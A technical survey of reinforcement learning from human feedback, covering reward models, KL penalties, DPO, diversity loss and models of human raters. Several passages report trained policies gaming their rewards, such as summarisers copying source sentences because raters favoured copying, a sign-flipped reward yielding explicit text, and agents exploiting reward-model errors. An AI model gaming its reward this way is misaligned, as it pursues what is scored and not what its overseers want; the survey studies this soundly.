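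Ratings can also come before the sentence is finished. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation*, Lam, Kreutzer and Riezler (2018) asked a simulated user to rate partial translations whenever the network's uncertainty about its words was unusually high. These ratings, requested about five times per sentence, improved quality more than ratings of complete translations did. They also noted that the next state is deterministic, so a translator's uncertainty is about the reward, not the environment dynamics.

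### Ratings from real people

An early attempt to learn from actual users failed. It used 148,000 ratings of translated product titles, which an e-commerce site had collected on a five-star scale. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the ratings were unreliable and tested how to get better ones. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs. Agreement between raters was low in both groups, at 0.23 for the five-point ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for each rater's tendency to score high or low raised agreement on the five-point ratings to 0.28.

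The researchers then trained one reward model on the five-point ratings and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had. They used each reward model to improve a German-to-English system with REINFORCE. The ratings model raised BLEU by 1.1 points and the comparison model by 0.8. Training directly on the 800 logged ratings, without a reward model to estimate ratings for new translations, raised it by only 0.5.

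This small experiment therefore favoured ratings over the comparisons that later became standard. It also anticipated a problem with learned rewards. The researchers made the system sample close to its most probable translations to keep it from straying far outside the reward model's training data. Language-model developers would soon build a similar restraint into the reward itself.

### Christiano's method comes to GPT-2

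In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, applied the control method to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. They used a version with 774 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In two style tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, with a happy tone in one and vivid physical description in the other. The other two tasks were summarising news articles and summarising Reddit posts.

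| | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Untrained network | Pretrained language model |
| Items compared | Two clips, usually from different situations | Four responses to the same prompt |
| Output of the reward model | A score for each step | A score for the whole response |
| Discount factor for the policy | 0.99 or 0.995 | 1 |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting policy | None | KL penalty |
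| Algorithm | A2C or TRPO | PPO |

A shared prompt removes the problem of unequal starting states. It also saves effort, because a rater who has read a long article once can judge four summaries of it. If the rater picks response $b$, the loss for the reward model is

$$-\log\frac{\exp r(x,y_b)}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}\exp r(x,y_i)},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula extended from two candidates to four. The researchers had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good raters used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the policy improved and they got used to better text. Comparisons avoided both problems.

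The reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces one number, so there were no step rewards to add up. The researchers tried to have the policy and the reward model share one network, but they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and two million training episodes for the policy. They could not train both well without overfitting the labels, so they kept the networks separate.

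In place of the reward model's score alone, PPO maximised

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The logarithm is positive when the policy makes a response more likely than the reference model does, and its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for using it. First, it preserves some randomness, as an entropy bonus does. Second, it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Third, it is part of the goal in the style tasks, where raters judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The optimal policy under such a penalty has an exact formula, which weights the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward.

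A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty while the researchers were asleep. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model learned to produce only that, whatever the prompt. The text was still fluent, which showed that a model can write well while pursuing the wrong goal.

The new setup partly kept the fixed length of the clips used in control. Style continuations were 24 tokens long and summaries at most 75. A continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 received a fixed score of −1, as did a summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75, so the policy had little freedom to choose when to stop.

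Raters preferred the model trained with 5,000 comparisons to the original GPT-2 in 88% of cases for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. Christiano and colleagues had used about as many comparisons for one Atari game. Using 20,000 made no clear difference. So little feedback was enough partly because the model could already write and only had to learn which style people wanted.

### One score, many token rewards

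Ziegler and colleagues wrote the penalty for a whole response, but PPO needs a reward for each action. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty divides naturally among them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the usual token reward, which it traces to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022. In formula form,

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if }t=T,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

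Each token's reward includes a KL penalty for that token, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. Suppose a response has four tokens, its score is 2.0 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The log-ratio in the table is the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The return-to-go is the undiscounted sum of rewards from that token onwards.

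| Token | Log-ratio | KL part of the reward | Score | Token reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | 1.95 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 2.0 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

The first log-ratio, 0.5, means that the policy was about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model to choose that token. The third token earns a small bonus because the policy was less likely than the reference model to choose it. The four log-ratios add up to 1.0, so the bandit reward for the whole response is 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.90, which equals the sum of the token-level rewards, the first token's return-to-go.

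These returns give almost no information about which token deserves the credit, since they differ by at most 0.07 and the differences come entirely from the KL penalty. If the second token was a mistake and the third recovered from it, only the critic's predictions can reveal the difference. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 1.5 from the prompt alone, and 1.6, 1.2 and 1.9 after the first, second and third tokens. If PPO relies on the critic as much as possible, with $\lambda=0$, the advantage of the second token is −0.02 + 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.42, and the advantage of the third is 0.01 + 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.71. The update makes the second token less likely and the third more likely.

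If PPO uses the observed returns instead, with $\lambda=1$, the second token has an advantage of 1.95 − 1.6 = 0.35, and the update makes it more likely. The same response and score can therefore make a token more or less likely, depending on how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions. If the critic predicted the same value everywhere, every token would receive nearly the same advantage, much as in a bandit problem.

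*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) calls InstructGPT's setting "a bandit environment" but adds a KL penalty at every token. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which presents a widely used kind of training software, still describes a single reward for the prompt and response, which ends the episode, together with a penalty on each token.

The agreement between the two views depends on the discount factor of 1. With 0.99 instead, the first token of a 75-token summary would keep about 48% of the final score. In a response of 500 tokens, the share would be

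$$0.99^{499}\approx 0.0066,$$

or less than 1%. A score of 2.0 would count as only 0.013 for the first token, so a KL cost of 0.05 on that token would outweigh it almost four times. Discounting would also reward the policy for finishing early whenever it expected a positive score, although raters had no such preference. For a robot, a fall 500 steps from now says little about the current torque. The opening words of an answer, however, can determine everything that follows.

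### Labels during training or before it

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether the policy still needs fresh comparisons during training. In the online version, they trained the reward model once before PPO began and 19 more times during it. Raters kept judging samples from the latest policy, more often early in training than late. In the offline version, raters judged only samples from the original language model, and the reward model then stayed fixed.

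Online data collection made little or no difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels, raters split 50–50 on happy text and preferred the online model 52% to 48% on descriptive text. On the summary tasks, with 60,000 labels, they preferred the online model 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, but its results table gives 64%.

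The evidence for an online advantage in summarisation is weaker than these percentages suggest. Each percentage is based on 1,024 texts, with three raters deciding each comparison by majority vote, but the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training runs and measure chance variation between them. On Reddit posts, raters preferred the model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000 60% of the time. More labels should not make a model worse, so differences of this size may come from luck in training. The test also used short responses and a KL penalty, which limited how far any policy could move from the samples in the offline data.

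### Summaries made of copied sentences

The online summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, although nothing in the network's design encouraged this. They did so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. They copied selectively. Across all Reddit posts, 28% of summaries began with the same three words as the post, but this fell to 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting or a filler such as "hi" or "so".

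Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only statements supported by the source. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. That model paraphrased more, but it often swapped names or combined sentences into something false. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to it instead of to plain GPT-2, it copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles, but only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate. The starting policy therefore strongly affected what the model learned from the same kind of human feedback.

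Raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases on Reddit and 84% on news, which accuracy does not explain. They also preferred an even simpler method, taking the first three sentences of the source, to the trained model's summaries in 55% and 60% of cases. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that some raters had probably used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since checking for it is much faster than checking a paraphrase. The policy had learned what the raters rewarded, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

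The labels were also noisy. When two researchers picked the best of four responses, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Researchers and hired raters agreed less than half the time. In the online setup, new labels were supposed to correct the reward model, but they had to reach it so quickly that some of a careless rater's answers could enter training before anyone noticed.

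### From a continuous stream to batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that fully online collection was not worth the trouble. Label collection, reward-model training and PPO all ran together, and a bug in any one of them could break the whole run. To study one part in isolation, the researchers had to switch temporarily to offline training. They proposed working in batches:

1. Collect comparisons of samples from the current policy.
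2. Train the reward model on them.
3. Freeze the reward model and run PPO against it.
4. Sample from the new policy and repeat.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this plan to Reddit posts. They began with a model trained on human-written summaries, then collected comparisons in batches, trained a reward model and ran PPO. These steps could be repeated, but the researchers did not follow the cycle exactly, because they changed their data collection and training procedures as labels accumulated. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that human judges preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references in 61% of cases. The drop from 96% in 2019 does not mean that the summaries were worse, because the earlier figure came from raters who also favoured copied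 text.

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to requests from OpenAI's customers. Its developers trained GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers, then trained a reward model on comparisons, and then ran PPO. Like the expert games that Ibarz and colleagues had shown their Atari agents, the demonstrations made the policy competent before it began learning from preferences. For the main version, the developers also mixed updates on pretraining text into PPO.

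The reference model changed along with the starting point. In 2019 it was a model trained only to continue text, whereas InstructGPT's penalty measured the distance from the model trained on demonstrations. The penalty also had to compensate for the loss of continuous labelling. The Atari experiments had shown that training against a frozen reward model can go wrong, and a language model trained in batches has a frozen reward model throughout each PPO run. According to the InstructGPT paper, the KL penalty was applied at every token to mitigate this danger, over-optimisation of the reward model.

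## How the KL penalty changes the goal of training, 2022–2026

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argued that language models would need the KL penalty even if the reward model were perfect. The argument concerns assumption 6, that the highest return is the whole goal.

Pure reward maximisation leads a language model to give one fixed response to each prompt. Expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring response, or divided in any way among responses that tie for first place. A robot that always walks with its best gait has solved its task, but a language model trained this way would write the same story for everyone who asked for one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite reports of less fluent and less varied text after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation,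 dialogue and code generation. Better exploration or a better reward would not prevent collapse, because it would happen even to a policy that had tried every possible text and received perfectly accurate scores.

They concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one. But they argue that a full distribution is still useful, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because a model's single most probable output is often poor.

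### The best policy under a KL penalty

The expected reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so the whole objective for a prompt $x$ fits under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if it added up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

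$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

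| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Optimum, β = 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.5, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing them by their sum, 2.79, gives the probabilities in the table. A policy that collapses to always answering C scores 0.39, a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61. This is worse than the reference model, which scores 0.70 without any training. The optimum scores 1.03.

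Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the posterior is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it is a sum over all possible texts. Training instead searches for the network whose distribution is closest to the posterior in KL divergence, which statisticians call variational inference.

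### Direct preference optimization

The formula also runs in the other direction, from a policy to the reward for which that policy is optimal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method (DPO) on this. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

In the example with β = 1, response C has a log-ratio of log(0.53/0.20) ≈ 0.97 and log Z is 1.03, which together give back its reward of 2. For real text the second term is unknown. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and both responses answer the same prompt:

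$$r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}+\underbrace{\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z(x)}_{=\,0}.$$

DPO puts the network being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and inserts this difference into the usual loss for a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right).$$

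Minimising this loss trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, a critic or sampling during training. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is largest when the network's implied rewards rank the rejected response higher.

In the derivation of DPO, the normalising constant cancels only because both responses share a prompt. The clips that Christiano and colleagues compared usually started in different states, each of which would have had its own constant. The derivation also treats a response as a single action, although later work showed that it can be interpreted at the token level. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and at least matched it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The two methods share an optimum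 only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, and a finite dataset does little to constrain responses that nobody compared.

### Is reinforcement learning the wrong framework?

Korbak and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning is not an adequate formal framework for fine-tuning language models. They argued that maximising reward without a KL penalty ruins the model, and that some methods that work well by minimising a divergence from a target distribution are not reinforcement learning. Their example, generative distributional control, averages over the target distribution's texts instead of the policy's and gets comparable results.

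In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tested a method that samples several responses to a prompt, keeps the one the reward model scores highest and trains on it with a supervised loss plus a KL term. Across sweeps of 100 training runs, 85% of the SuperHF runs increased the reward, compared with 15% of the PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs diverged. The PPO figures come from one implementation and one range of settings, so they are weak evidence that PPO is inherently unstable. The SuperHF results do show that a learned reward and a KL penalty can be combined without a policy-gradient algorithm.

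Control research itself supplies a counterexample to the broader conclusion. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which Tuomas Haarnoja used in a 2018 thesis to teach robots diverse skills, adds the policy's entropy to the objective. If the reference policy gives each of $N$ actions the same probability, then

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)-\log N,$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform reference, a connection that Nayak, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, also point out. For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by β, so it keeps some variety and is still the solution to a reinforcement-learning problem.

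The penalised objective can also be described as a regularised Markov decision process, a generalisation from 2019 that allows rewards to change as the policy changes. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) notes that the KL part of a token's reward changes in this way, which an ordinary Markov decision process does not allow.

Assumption 6 is thus part of the classical objective of maximising return, but reinforcement learning as a whole does not require it. The reference distribution matters more in text generation than in control, because a uniform distribution over tokens produces gibberish, while a uniform distribution over joint torques is a reasonable starting point for a robot. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) still treats RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution, but also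 borrows from reinforcement learning to reduce the noise in distribution-matching gradients.

### How much variety preference training removes

Preference training reduces the variety of a model's outputs even with the KL penalty, which in theory preserves it. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared summarisers built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model before and after PPO, drawing 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After PPO, the summaries of a single post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference.

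Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by much less. The reward model alone does not explain this, because variety across posts stayed about the same or rose when Kirk and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of 16 samples from the original summariser. They found no meaningful differences for models that follow general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short outputs.

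One summarization experiment varied the KL penalty coefficient, β, from 0.01 to 1. According to the formula for the optimal policy, a large enough β should bring the trained policy back to the reference model, which writes more varied summaries. In the experiment, a higher β made the summaries of each post less varied and generally worse. PPO had probably not come close to the theoretical optimum, so the formula is a poor guide to how changing β affects a real training run.

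### When the optimum itself has little variety

Even perfect optimisation may not preserve much. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compared the optimal probabilities of two responses, which removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

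A β of 0.001 has been described as a common setting. If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$, times as likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps every action's probability above zero and concludes that it prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability of $10^{-43}$ is effectively zero.

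Equal rewards cause a different problem. If two correct solutions both receive a reward of 1 and the reference model produces the first 15 times as often as the second, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues correct for this by giving good but unlikely responses extra reward. Here the rarer solution would get an extra $\beta\log 15\approx2.7\beta$, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. In their experiments, this increased variety without reducing quality.

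Other researchers have changed the direction of the penalty. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses. The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it penalises the policy for making any of them much less likely. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on checkable answers used one style of solution with the reverse KL and several with the forward KL. However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reported better results with the reverse KL for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, probably because the forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

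*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a limit for the forward KL too. Suppose the best strategy has a probability of 0.2 in the reference model and its reward exceeds all others by 16β. At the optimum, that strategy takes at least 95% of the probability under a forward penalty and more than 99.9999% under a reverse penalty.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

From 2025 on, most of the evidence comes from training on verifiable rewards, such as those for correct answers to mathematics problems, instead of human preferences. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as a baseline. Its original objective includes a KL penalty. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) explains that DAPO, a widely used variant, removes the penalty to encourage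 exploration. In *Lecture 10* (2026), Lambert lists GLM-5 and the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 among those without a penalty, and says developers can do without it partly because automatic checks are much harder to exploit than reward models.

Removing the penalty brings assumption 6 back. Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and an incorrect one 0.5. As β approaches zero, the optimal probabilities of the correct answers approach 0.6 and 0.4, which are the reference model's probabilities rescaled after excluding the incorrect answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this restricted model the natural target. When β is exactly zero, every way of splitting the probability between the two correct answers is equally good, including never giving the second. The starting policy and the details of the algorithm then determine how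 much variety remains.

In practice, much of the variety in a model's answers disappears. On a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, *ReCo* (2026) measured a final entropy of 0.041 with GRPO and 0.164 with its own reweighted version. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that GRPO made a model more confident in both its right and wrong answers. The loss of variety also spreads from one question to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that trained models gave fewer different answers than the base model even to questions they had never solved, where variety would have been most useful.

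DAPO counters the fall in entropy by raising the upper clipping limit, typically from 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, clipping takes effect once a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The higher limit gives rare tokens more room to rise. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared this change with a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) and an adaptive entropy bonus. All three slowed the fall in entropy, and the KL penalty also made training more stable. The final recipe combined the KL penalty with the higher limit.

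Dropping the KL penalty is not clearly better than keeping it. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept a KL term but updated the reference policy during training, and scored up to six percentage points higher than DAPO on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. In its analysis, the penalty preserves variety when the base model is already capable, but hinders learning when the base model gives a valid step a low probability.

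When models use tools over many turns, the main restraint is now on how far the policy being trained moves from the one that generated the response. A gap can arise because the generation and training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, or because the policy changes while a long response is still under way. Lambert describes methods that ignore a token's gradient when this gap is too large. These methods keep the updates reliable but do not pull the policy back towards the reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, instabilities did not appear below five turns and increased beyond ten. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero.

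## What raters are assumed to compare, 2022–2025

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them, but it doesn't specify what a clip's score measures. Christiano and colleagues used partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued that people instead judge regret, how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

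### Partial return and regret

Suppose an agent in a grid has to reach a goal five steps away and receives −1 for every step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will choose each equally often, although most people would probably prefer the first.

Regret also depends on where a clip starts and ends. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy can expect from state $s$. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip $c$ with $T$ steps is

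$$\mathrm{regret}(c)=V^*(s_0)-\Bigl(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t+V^*(s_T)\Bigr).$$

Both clips start in a state worth −5. The first clip earns −2 and ends in a state worth −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second also earns −2 but ends in a state worth −7, so its regret is 4. The regret model puts negated regrets into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of partial returns and predicts that raters will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

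When outcomes are partly random, Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck by defining regret as the sum of $-A^*(s_t,a_t)$, where $A^*$ is the advantage under the best policy. A clip of someone winning the lottery has a high partial return, but it has regret if buying the ticket was a bad decision. The model assumes that people can recognise good decisions and care about them more than about luck.

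Other proposals assume less of raters. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that raters compare the "bootstrapped return", the reward within the clip plus their own estimate of the final state's value. The model in *SP3O* lies between partial return and regret, and requires less knowledge of the environment dynamics than regret does.

### A test with 50 people

Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery van moving on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each step took away one or two points depending on the road surface, while coins added a point and roadblocks removed one. The subjects learned these rules with the points expressed as money, practised driving the van and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. The researchers excluded people who did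 badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

| Model of the rater | Prediction loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, although neither model predicted individual choices well. Within each group of pairs that had the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

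The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The partial-return model's results depended on a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve them. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random driving.

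These subjects knew the rules and could see the whole map. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people with less expertise will be worse at recognising the best behaviour, so the result may not apply to raters watching an unfamiliar robot.

### Why the two models agree on single responses

The disagreement disappears under three conditions: actions have certain outcomes, both clips start in the same state, and both run to the end of the episode. Certain outcomes allow the formula above. A finished episode has no further reward to come, so $V^*(s_T)=0$. The shared starting value then cancels:

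$$\mathrm{regret}(c^2)-\mathrm{regret}(c^1)=\bigl(V^*(s_0)-R(c^2)\bigr)-\bigl(V^*(s_0)-R(c^1)\bigr)=R(c^1)-R(c^2),$$

where $R$ is the partial return. The two models give exactly the same probabilities.

Two complete responses to one prompt meet all three conditions because they start from the same text, each token is added to the end, and nothing follows the end token. In control, the choice of rater model mattered because clips had different starting states and fixed lengths (assumption 7). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids short clips in control too. It labels complete trajectories by their total reward because partial-return labels on short clips do not match human judgments, but this makes credit assignment harder.

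The two rater models no longer agree when a response is only one part of a conversation. Suppose a user asks a vague question, and one reply guesses at the meaning, earns a reward of 1 and ends the conversation. Another reply asks what the user meant, which earns nothing at first but leads to an answer worth 3. A rater who counts only the reward within the turn prefers the guess, while a rater who judges by regret prefers the clarifying question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) also expect the choice of rater model to matter for language models once training covers longer sequences of decisions.

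### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons do not determine the zero point of step rewards, just as they do not determine it for scores of whole responses. Under the partial-return model, adding a constant $k$ to the reward for every step adds $kT$ to the return of each clip of $T$ steps. This cancels in the difference between two such clips, so comparisons of equally long clips contain no information about $k$. The constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length, since every return changes by the same amount. If the agent can influence when an episode ends, the constant can change which behavior is best. In the grid example, adding 2 to each reward turns −1 per step into +1, and the best policy then avoids the goal for as long as it can.

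Knox and colleagues suspect this problem is one reason researchers often fix episode length. The corresponding bias in imitation learning can be strong. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents whose rewards were always positive kept going until the time limit in every environment.

For a response with a single score, the constant is harmless. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, it multiplies the weight of every response by $e^{k/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ removes it. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. If the reward model scores each token, however, a response of $T$ tokens gains $kT$:

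$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+kT}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $k=0.01$, 50 extra tokens multiply a response's weight by $e^5$, or about 148. With $k=-0.01$, they divide it by 148. The policy learns to write longer or shorter answers because of $k$, which is unrelated to their quality. A rater's preference for long answers is a separate cause of length bias and would be visible in the comparisons.

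Comparing items of different lengths can determine the constant added to every step's reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that comparisons between clips of any two lengths determine the reward for every possible step. These include comparisons of a single step with an empty clip, which show whether the step is worth more than nothing. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who follow the partial-return model exactly, including its random errors.

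Comparisons of complete episodes determine less about the reward at each step. Reward can be moved from one step to another without changing any predicted preference, as long as the differences between episode totals stay the same. Comparing finished responses of different lengths can therefore rule out a constant bonus per token, but it does not show which tokens contributed to the score.

### Learning an advantage and using it as a reward

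*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that if raters judge by regret but the designers of the reward model assume partial return, the network learns the optimal advantage function, which the training algorithm then uses as a reward. The mistake can't be seen in the code because both models of the rater add up one number per step for each segment and pass the difference between the two sums to a logistic function.

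If the network learns the advantage perfectly, the mistake is harmless. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so a policy gets the highest possible return, 0, by always taking the best action. An agent needs to look only one step ahead, which makes the discount factor irrelevant. It doesn't need reinforcement learning either, since it could pick the action with the highest advantage.

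The regret model may help explain why human comparisons worked well in some control tasks. The raters who gave Enduro agents credit for progress towards passing a car were judging roughly as the model predicts. The model cannot explain the runs in which synthetic comparisons beat the true reward, because the program that made those comparisons used partial return.

In practice, a network learns the advantage only approximately, so the undetermined constant becomes a problem again. If the learned values around some loop of states add up to more than zero, an agent that treats them as rewards can repeat the loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent tries to end the episode, whether or not it should.

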